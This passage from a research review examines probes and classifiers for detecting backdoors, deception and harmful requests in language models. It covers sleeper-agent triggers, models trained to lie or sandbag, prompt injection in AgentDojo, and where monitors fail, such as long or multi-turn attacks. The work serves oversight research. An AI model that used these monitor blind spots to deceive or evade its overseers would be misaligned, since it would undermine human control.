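However, planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect. A sleeper agent learns a sharp switch between two kinds of response from many consistent examples, so its hidden states before a hostile reply may differ from its ordinary ones in a large and uniform way that even a crude contrast could detect. A model that learns bad behaviour gradually, from varied data, may show no such switch. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gives a similar warning about its own planted backdoors.

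A larger set of planted backdoors shows how much the details of training matter. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the final results of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. One experiment used 40 language models, some with several backdoors, and in each backdoor a fixed phrase triggered a fixed response. Unlike Anthropic's probes, the probes in this experiment learned from examples that contained the trigger, with a separate probe for each backdoor and layer.

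The researchers cut off each triggered prompt right after the trigger and read the hidden state at the last token. A probe could do well just by recognising the trigger's last word, so in one version of the experiment they ended the harmless prompts with the same word. At the input to the first layer, where the hidden state reflects only the last token, these probes did no better than chance. Their performance then rose and levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers. By then, the model had apparently combined the words of the trigger into a signal that a linear probe could read.

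At the best layer for each backdoor, AUROC averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. The gap between these two figures comes mostly from one feature of the training:

| Position of the response in the training examples | Average AUROC at the best layer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the trigger | 0.998 | 0.003 |
| Anywhere after the trigger | 0.865 | 0.035 |

The length of the trigger, the number of passes through the training data and the share of poisoned examples made little difference. However, the share of poisoned examples was always 1% or 2%, which is too narrow a range to test whether rarity affects a backdoor as it affects other exceptions.

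The lower figure may partly reflect how Reese and colleagues labelled the data. They counted a backdoor as active only if the response appeared within the next 50 tokens. When the response can come anywhere, the hidden state at the trigger may not yet determine whether it will appear within those 50 tokens. Both figures are also slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the test data.

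These results show that a linear probe can detect a trigger it has already seen. Each probe was trained on examples of the same backdoor it later had to detect, so the results don't show that a probe could find an unknown trigger.

Reese and colleagues also looked for a backdoor without labelled examples. They trained sparse autoencoders on a clean model and on a backdoored one triggered by the word "playfully", then compared the features active with and without the trigger. The features in the backdoored model overlapped less at several layers, but the same happened with a harmless word, so the comparison didn't isolate the backdoor.

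Other TrojAI detectors examine a whole model and estimate whether it has a backdoor. The four best scored perfectly on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On a test that included 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely and fell to roughly chance in the worst case. This supports the suspicion that the strong, consistent backdoors researchers usually study are easier to detect than weaker ones.

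### Finding a trigger from its neighbours

Activation-matched fine-tuning, a method from September 2026, looks for prompts near a trigger. It needs a suspect model and a similar public model that the investigator trusts. The investigator trains the trusted model to copy the suspect's hidden states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, minimising

average over prompts of Σ ‖h_trusted − h_suspect‖², summed over layers

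Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The investigator then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those where they still disagree:

score = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of h_trusted and h_suspect), summed over layers

One test model quotes Voldemort whenever a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group that only mentions Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and the group that expresses an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group meets the backdoor's condition, but together they give an investigator a good idea of what it is.

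The next table compares triggers with near misses, which are prompts that resemble a trigger but don't meet its condition. Scores are in standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and a score over about 1.6 is in the top 5%.

| Trigger | Actual trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
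| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |

The near misses stand out in three of these models but not in the fourth. So a trigger can affect the hidden states for similar prompts even when the bad behaviour doesn't extend to them. The equivalent for verbs would be a speaker who hesitates over words similar to *go* but still inflects them correctly.

The Harry Potter backdoor, too, was an exception that started out too broad, like the child's "I truck myself", and became narrower during training. At first, it often fired on prompts that weren't triggers. The warning signal appeared within a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. The training data included prompts that resembled the triggers, paired with normal answers, which presumably taught the model to respond only to the real triggers.

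The test was somewhat favourable to the method. The researchers had a language model write the 518 groups without telling it about the backdoors, but they asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. They also tested only models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, which the researchers had not planted.

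A trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters is harder to find, because no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. The method can flag such a trigger if the investigator happens to include it, but is not expected to lead anyone to it from ordinary prompts. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that if trigger inputs are as unpredictable as a cryptographic pseudorandom function, no efficient probe can predict them meaningfully better than chance. This argument is strongest for a monitor that has to predict triggers from the inputs alone. A model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe may be able to read the result from the model's hidden states.

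## Deception: one concept or several, 2025 to 2026

Most research on lie detection defines a lie as an assertion that the model believes to be false. This definition covers invented citations, false reports to a manager and polite agreement with a user's mistake, though people wouldn't normally treat these as the same offence. A model might represent them all along one direction, or it might have a separate pattern for each. The sleeper-agent probes were built in the hope that dangerous behaviour would have a single direction.

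### Honest and dishonest instructions

The standard way to train a deception probe doesn't require the model to lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives an example. One system prompt tells the model that it is an honest AI assistant, and another tells it that it is a deceptive one. In both cases, a user asks for a fact, and the researchers supply the same opening for the reply, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". They omit the last five words of the fact, so the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely.

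The probe uses only the hidden states at this reply's tokens. The tokens are identical in the two conversations, so any difference between the hidden states must come from the instruction. Ideally, that difference reflects an intention to deceive. To score a new reply, the probe computes its weighted sum at each token and averages the results.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced this design in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested the probe on a model that concealed insider trading, on characters with an incentive to lie, and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation). Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the resulting AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. This looks very much like a regular pattern, because a probe trained on simple facts worked on insider trading.

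Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce one of the headline results, a 96% detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, only by repeating an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the detection threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in the role-playing test. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

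The probe also fired on some honest replies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a probe of this kind flagged a lot of harmless fiction. In another of their examples, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

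### A probe for each type of lie

Natarajan and colleagues suspected that a single probe was too general to detect different types of deception well. They had a language model write instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, as well as reworded versions of the general pair. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B and tested them on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

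| Instruction pair | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| General honest/deceptive pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair for all ten datasets | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific pair for each dataset | 0.797 |

A universal probe gained 0.032, while matching the probe to the type of deception could gain 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The highest of many noisy scores would probably beat the universal probe's score even if the type of deception made no difference.

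Two checks suggest that the types are meaningful. The probe that performed best on half of a dataset also performed best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The researchers also generated new test sets for each type. The matching probe beat the general one on 12 of the 16, but it ranked among the top three on only eight.

In a separate experiment with 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. The instruction pair therefore mattered far more than the facts. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect intent and not content, but the instructions in a pair could differ in ways other than intent. The 70.6% figure also depends on how varied the instruction pairs were.

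The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. Those for bluffing, concealment, impersonation, overt lies, partial truths and lying under pressure formed a looser group, with an average correlation of 0.53. The counterfeiting probe resembled none of the others. This is roughly the pattern expected of a quasi-regular domain, although the similarity between white lies and forgery is less obvious than that between *sing* and *ring*.

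Training on more varied instruction pairs does not reliably improve the probes. Cooney and colleagues retrained the standard probe for 31 models on the more varied data of Natarajan and colleagues. On a broad test of lying, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains for some models and large losses for others.

### General and specific directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives the account closest to a quasi-regular domain. Its dataset contains true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer for the one the user prefers. The probes did no better when the prompt asked for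 a dishonest character, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

A single linear probe trained on all of these domains did about as well as the specialised probes. Sycophantic lies are therefore exceptions to what the other probes learned, but one linear probe can still cover them along with the other domains. Similarly, one set of weights in Rumelhart and McClelland's toy network could produce both the rule and its exception once the training data included both.

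Ying and colleagues then removed the directions that worked in every domain, followed by those that several domains shared. The remaining directions still separated true statements from false ones within their own domain, but performed close to chance in others. General, shared and domain-specific directions can evidently exist in the same hidden states. Some of the domain-specific ones may reflect quirks of a dataset, since a language model wrote most of the statements.

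Their work also shows why a low cosine similarity between two probes is weak evidence that they detect different concepts. Suppose hidden states vary widely along one axis, with a variance of 100, and hardly at all along another, with a variance of 1. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. Ying and colleagues instead weight each axis by the covariance of the test data, Σ:

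similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

For these two probes, the measure is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or 0.83. They rank most examples alike because the examples vary little along the axis on which the probes disagree. The measure predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity). This is partly to be expected, because the measure equals the correlation between two probes' scores, and one of those probes comes from the test domain and is nearly always right on that domain's examples.

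Assistant training seems to make sycophancy more of an exception. Probes trained on the factual types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

Lies that a model tells on instruction also differ from those it tells unprompted. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the directions for the two kinds of lie in Llama-3.1-70B, where chance is 0.011. A probe trained on spontaneous lies reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones, but the best AUROC for training on instructed lies and testing on spontaneous ones was 0.918. A probe trained to recognise instructed fabrications identified only 16% of spontaneous ones.

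*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a wider gap. Its detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on prompted deception but 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous deception. Fewer than one in ten of the deceptive test replies were spontaneous. If the training data had a similar mix, the detectors had few spontaneous examples to learn from. Luikham's probes trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.981 on other spontaneous lies, so a linear probe can detect them when it is trained on suitable examples.

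A change of language seems to affect deception probes less than a change in the kind of lie does. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUC of 1.000.

### Features that agree in training and come apart later

The Boeing example suggests one reason why a probe can fail on a new kind of lie. In the standard training pairs, the reply is always the beginning of a true statement. This reply follows the system prompt when the instruction is to be honest, but seems to disobey it when the instruction is to be deceptive. A probe could therefore learn to detect disobedience. A spokesperson ordered to protect Boeing disobeys by telling the truth, so such a probe could miss the spokesperson's lies.

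*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests this with cases where telling the truth means disobeying instructions. A probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type fell from 0.862 on the model's own replies to 0.170 on these cases, and their role-playing probe fell from 0.941 to 0.393. A third probe, built from the answers "Yes" and "No" to a question about being deceptive, rose from 0.196 to 0.956. These probes seem to measure, at least partly, whether the model is following instructions.

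Jayabahu studied the same problem in September 2026 with a game simple enough to show exactly what goes wrong. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Each conversation belongs in one of four boxes:

| | True value is 0 | True value is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model should answer 1** | Rival | Ally |
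| **Model should answer 0** | Ally | Rival |

A probe trained only on allies is trained on conversations from the bottom-left and top-right boxes. A vertical line down the middle, which sorts conversations by the truth, separates these boxes perfectly. So does a horizontal line across the middle, which sorts them by the answer the model should give. For rivals, the vertical line is still right about the truth every time, but the horizontal line is wrong every time.

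A real probe may mix the two features:

score = a × truth + b × answer

For allies, the score is a + b when the true value is 1 and 0 when the true value is 0, so any positive a and b separate the two values perfectly. For rivals, the score is a when the true value is 1 and b when it is 0. With a = 1 and b = 3, the probe scores every rival conversation whose true value is 0 above every one whose true value is 1, and no test on allies would have revealed this.

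Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. The prescribed answer for rivals is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on allies and rivals scored 1.000, so a linear probe could still read the truth, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or lost it.

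In another experiment, two probes both scored perfectly on new ally conversations under the same prompt. On the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. This gap came entirely from the examples each probe was trained on.

The mixed probe had advantages besides separating the two features. It was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which a safety team may not have. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have been reading a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore made the model work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe performed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it wasn't just copying a word from the prompt. But none of the models tested on the queue version lied reliably.

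### Choosing where the probe looks

One remedy is to collect examples that separate the coinciding features. Yoo and Skapars tried another in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (September 2026), restricting what the probe can read. They trained probes on role-playing lies in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging.

They first found the principal components of the training data, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. They then searched the top 100 for a small set on which a probe trained on role-playing would also work in a new setting. They used labelled examples from the new setting to choose the components, but only role-playing examples to set the probe's weights.

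| Components available to the probe | False insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 14 found by the search | 0.929 | 0.832 |

With the right components, the role-playing probe came close to probes trained directly on the new settings, which scored 0.936 and 0.869. The full hidden state already contained the useful information, but features specific to role-playing worked at least as well on the training examples. Using the components the original probe relied on most was no better than using the full hidden state.

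A safety team can't run this search for a kind of lie it has never seen. Yoo and Skapars therefore showed a language model the role-playing examples at the two extremes of each component and asked whether the contrast seemed likely to generalise. Using the 19 components it rated highest closed 78% of the gap to the search's score on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. On a third test, where the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. These results come from one model and one training set.

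These experiments make a failed probe weaker evidence that a model stores lies as if in a lookup table. Training a probe on examples of one kind of lie usually helps it detect new lies of the same kind, which shouldn't happen if the model stored each lie as a separate case. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest, AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Quirks of each dataset may account for some of that success, but the failures on new kinds of lie look more like the result of gaps in the training data than a sign of memorised exceptions like the verb form *went*.

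### Current scores, and models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Their benchmark, Varied Deception, has about 5,000 examples, with 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. The standard instruction-pair probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.95, depending on the model. All the detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

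The researchers also fine-tuned two Qwen models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. For example, one version invents citations in answers about AI safety, and another has a fixed belief about the user's gender but claims not to know it. The table compares lies told on instruction with these trained lies. Each cell gives the median balanced accuracy, then AUROC.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
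|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.50 / 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe still scored many trained lies higher than honest answers, but its alarm threshold no longer separated the two well. A language model that read the suspect model's written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this language model because the researchers kept only lies where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

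Lookup-like storage is a more serious possibility here. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn the reply as a reflex, with no sense that it is false. In either case, a lie detector would have nothing to find. They tested the gender models for this with new tasks, such as translating a sentence into a language that marks the speaker's gender. The models acted on their hidden belief in 60% to 78% of cases, which is more than a reflex would explain.

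The type of lie accounts for some of the drop. When the researchers instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy was already at chance. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, so its lower score on the trained models probably comes from the fine-tuning.

Denials of knowledge are also the hardest case on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 on Llama-3.3-70B's false claims not to know the answers to hazardous questions. In many of these cases, a lie and an honest reply are the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

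Al Zami and colleagues built a direction for knowledge by putting the same denials after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. With the threshold set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of their six detectors caught half the lies in the whole benchmark on any model.

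Training probes on much broader data may help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of true and false statements. In almost all of these, the conversation shows whether the statement is false. They tested the probes on denials of hidden goals, where the same words can be a lie from one model and honest from another. Seven of their eight test models came from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models.

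This is the best evidence so far for a general concept of falsehood, but it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from variety. These probes are small neural networks that read many layers and tokens, not linear classifiers, and the two teams selected their test cases differently. Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, then comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", worked about as well (a median of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe). On politically motivated falsehoods from Chinese models, averaging linear probes over several layers was enough to reach at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

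The clearest failure, with an AUROC of 0.63, was on the remaining model, which deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has this goal when asked. AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues had found that, on 94% of new maths questions, such models reasoned about underperforming, so the behaviour extends well beyond the training examples, even if the model's awareness of it depends on the context.

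## What the evidence predicts for monitoring

Linear maps can read memorised capital cities, and a probe can detect the effect of an arbitrary trigger, so the hypothesis that linear monitors catch rules and miss exceptions is too simple. A more careful version still makes predictions, but researchers have to decide whether a concept is rule-like without looking at how well the probe does. Otherwise they could call any concept the probe detects a rule and any concept it misses an exception.

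One way to decide is to hold out cases from the model's training as well as the probe's. A developer could train a model to refuse every kind of harmful request except those about weapons, then ask it about weapons. If it refuses, its refusals extend to new cases much as -ed extends to new verbs, whatever a probe finds. This takes more work than training a probe, but a small model would be enough for a first test.

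### Four predictions

If a concept is rule-like, a probe trained on some topics and languages should rank cases correctly in others, although it may need a new alarm threshold there. The harm direction that worked across 23 languages fits this prediction. The prediction would fail if AUROC dropped towards 0.5 on a new topic that the model treats like the old ones.

If a behaviour is encoded like a memorised exception, a probe should detect it only in cases similar to the probe's training examples. Deception probes improve when they are matched to the type of lie, but this supports the prediction only weakly, because gaps in the training data could also explain the improvement. A probe that detected such a behaviour without training on anything similar would count against the prediction.

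Frequent exceptions should be easier to read with a probe than rare ones, but the evidence for this is only correlational for facts and scarce for safety concepts. Researchers could test it by planting the same backdoor in several copies of a model, varying the number of training examples that contain the trigger from ten to ten thousand, and training every probe on the same number of examples. They should compare only copies in which the backdoor works reliably, because unreliable backdoors seem to be harder to detect however often the trigger appeared in training.

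Finally, a probe may be able to detect a shared concept even if it cannot detect the inputs that trigger it. Suppose a model has 20 backdoors with unrelated triggers and equally hostile replies. Using ten of the backdoors, researchers could train one probe on the prompts and another on the hidden states just before the reply, then test both on the other ten. Only the second probe should work, because the triggers look random and the first probe has no pattern to learn. The main risk to this prediction is that each backdoor produces its own internal state, in which case the second probe would fail too.

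### Testing one concept

A team with ten categories of harmful request, each matched with harmless requests on the same topic, should hold out one whole category at a time. If it holds out random examples instead, the probe will have been trained on requests similar to every test case, or even on the same requests. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a benchmark for predicting refusals were also in its training set. Removing them hardly changed the results, but a team can't know in advance whether such overlap will affect its own.

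Next, the team should use a random-label control to check whether the probe could have memorised its training requests. It can then add perhaps 1, 4, 16 and 64 examples from the held-out category to the training set and measure the score on the rest of the category. If the concept is encoded like a rule, the score should be high from the start. If it is encoded like a family of exceptions, such as *sing* and *ring*, a few examples should improve detection of the whole family. If it is stored like entries in a lookup table, each new example should help only with near copies of itself.

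A fall in detection can also come from a threshold that no longer fits, so the team should report AUROC separately from the detection and false-alarm rates at the old threshold. If AUROC is still high, harmless examples from the new category are enough to set a new threshold. The number needed depends on how few false alarms the team can accept. Suppose it sets the threshold at the highest score among n independent harmless examples. The probability that the true false-alarm rate is above α is then

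(1 − α)ⁿ

To bring this probability below 5%, the team needs 59 independent harmless examples for a false-alarm limit of 5%, but 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 for this purpose, which is too few even for a limit of 10%.

The last step is to steer the model along the probe's direction and then ablate that direction. The table lists the most likely meaning of each outcome.

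| Outcome | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| High AUROC on held-out categories, and the old threshold works | A shared concept that the probe can already detect |
| High AUROC, but the old threshold fails | A shared concept whose scores have shifted |
| Low AUROC that rises for the whole category after a few examples | A family with its own direction, or a gap in the original training data |
| Low AUROC that rises only for near copies | Lookup-like storage, or a pattern that isn't linear |
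| High AUROC, but steering and ablation change nothing | Information that is present but that the model may not use |

### Why one direction may not do everything

Removing a direction from a model's hidden states may not stop a behaviour, even if that direction detects the relevant concept and can be used to steer the model. Suppose the first number in a hidden state determines whether a model refuses, and the second represents how blunt the request is. Harmless requests are at (0, 0). Half the harmful requests are mildly worded, at (1, 0), and half are blunt, at (1, 6). The difference between the harmful and harmless averages is (1, 3).

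This direction detects every harmful request, because the weighted sum x + 3y is 0 for harmless requests, 1 for mild harmful ones and 19 for blunt ones. It also steers the model, since adding it to a harmless request gives (1, 3), and the 1 causes a refusal. But ablating it from a mild harmful request gives

(1, 0) − (1/10) × (1, 3) = (0.9, −0.3)

The request keeps 90% of its refusal signal. To silence refusal, researchers would have to remove (1, 0).

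A monitor only has to detect a concept, so it can still be useful when ablation fails to remove that concept. In this example, though, most of the score for a blunt request comes from its wording, which an attacker can change without changing the harm. Ablation can also fail because later layers compute the concept again, in which case the probe may have found the right direction.

### How an average hides the exceptions

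Suppose a monitor screens 1,000 harmful episodes, each of which is one conversation or one task by an agent. In 950 of them the harm is of a shared kind, which the monitor catches 95% of the time. The other 50 are exceptions, which it catches 10% of the time. Its recall, the share of all harmful episodes it catches, is

(950 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.10) / 1,000 = 90.75%

The exceptions are only 5% of the episodes but account for 45 of the 92.5 expected misses, nearly half. If the two kinds of episode were equally common, the same monitor's recall would fall to 52.5%. The mix matters a great deal when people are trying to evade the monitor, because they will move towards whatever it misses.

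False alarms are a separate problem, which gets worse as the harm gets rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives an example of a low rate. When the company monitored its own use of the model, it found the model working around safeguards, or starting other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

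If 0.01% of completions are harmful, a million completions include 100 harmful ones. A monitor with 90.75% recall catches about 91 of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless completions, it raises 9,999 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For about half the alarms to be real, the monitor can flag only around 0.01% of the harmless completions.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) considers a hypothetical customer-service system in which a missed error costs $50 and a needless review costs $0.42. Reviewing flagged drafts is then worthwhile if more than 0.84% of them contain an error, so it would save money even if 99 of every 100 flags were false alarms. Adding a second, noisier monitor becomes worthwhile when errors rise from 2% to 20% of queries. Blocking an innocent user may cost far more than a review,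 so a monitor that blocks automatically needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

### From a good score to a useful alarm

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no developer would use. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, a monitor that Gao built from activations and text features had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of cases at a threshold set to allow at most 5% false alarms. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with probes that detect an AI agent's mistakes in using tools. To catch 90% of the mistakes, the probes had to flag about 34% of the correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50 to 60% in models with about 8 billion.

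False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because a monitor may check them many times during a task. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten checks is about 40%.

Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains a planted instruction meant to divert the agent. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, made ten attempts at each task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting whether the agent would follow the planted instruction in a single attempt. But at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the instruction at least once. For another probe, a threshold meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% on the test tasks. The sample is small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance, so the test tasks probably differed from those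 used to set the threshold.

Training a probe for the thresholds it will use may help, though the evidence is mixed. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe for false-alarm rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. Training for rates up to 5% made detection worse.

### Probes in use

Google DeepMind has used probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes mostly on short prompts and tested them on other kinds of prompts. The table compares two linear probes, the attention probe they selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to judge the same requests. The first linear probe averages the scores of all tokens, while the second takes the highest value of a moving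 average of those scores.

| Test | Linear, average | Linear, highest | Attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by a language model missed | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
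| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The first probe missed nearly every attack in a very long prompt, probably because it averages scores across all tokens. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and the rest of a 900,000-token prompt scores 0, the average is about 0.001. The misses look like the failure expected for an exception, but the second probe uses the same kind of linear score and missed only 1.7% of these attacks, so the information needed to detect them was present. However, a single suspicious passage is enough to trigger the second probe, and it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

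The attention probe learns which tokens to weight and averages over short windows. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Flash, which classified only the requests with inconclusive probe scores. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. The weighting counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. None of these methods much reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

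Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the conversation, and the final score weights the two scores about equally. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

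According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the original version, and refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The probe doesn't explain the fall in refusals, since a system with two language-model classifiers and no probe refused only 0.036% of traffic in the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues. The probe's clearest benefit is that it cut the compute this two-stage system needs by a factor of about eight. Testers also found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt with the probe (one in about 198,000 attempts, against five in 569,000 without it), but the difference could easily be chance.

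For cyberattacks, the probe on Claude Fable 5.1 has an easier task, which is to flag any conversation related to cybersecurity. Anthropic then combines the probe's output with a language-model classifier's to decide whether to block the conversation. A topic is more likely than harmful intent to have a single shared direction, so the linear probe handles the more rule-like part of the problem. OpenAI introduced activation classifiers for sensitive domains with two of its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, and acknowledges that its cyber safeguards can inconvenience harmless users.

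False alarms can be concentrated too. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's safety classifiers triggered 42% of the time on one benchmark, FrontierBench, until a revision reduced this to 5%. Someone whose ordinary work resembles an attack can be refused often even when the average refusal rate is tiny.

### Linear or nonlinear monitors

A nonlinear probe can learn rules that no weighted sum can express. For example, a request might be dangerous only when two features are both present or both absent, as with the colour of an Othello stone. Linear probes also did worse overall in the Gemini tests. The better of the two had a weighted error of 6.2%, compared with 2.6% for the selected attention probe. Kramár and colleagues found that the attention probe's advantage persisted when they resampled their training runs.

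Much of that advantage, however, may come from how the probe combines tokens rather than from a nonlinear encoding of harm. Cunningham and colleagues kept their probe linear but changed its training. They averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't raise an alarm, and gave the most weight to the places where its harm scores were highest. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get past Claude's safeguards, this probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, though it did worse when it used fewer layers.

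More flexible probes also memorise more, as Li and Subramani found with verbs, and their flexibility doesn't make up for examples missing from the training data. An ordinary attention probe for Gemini missed 88% of attacks in long prompts, but the same design missed 1.3% after training on long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, so Kramár and colleagues looked for a better design.

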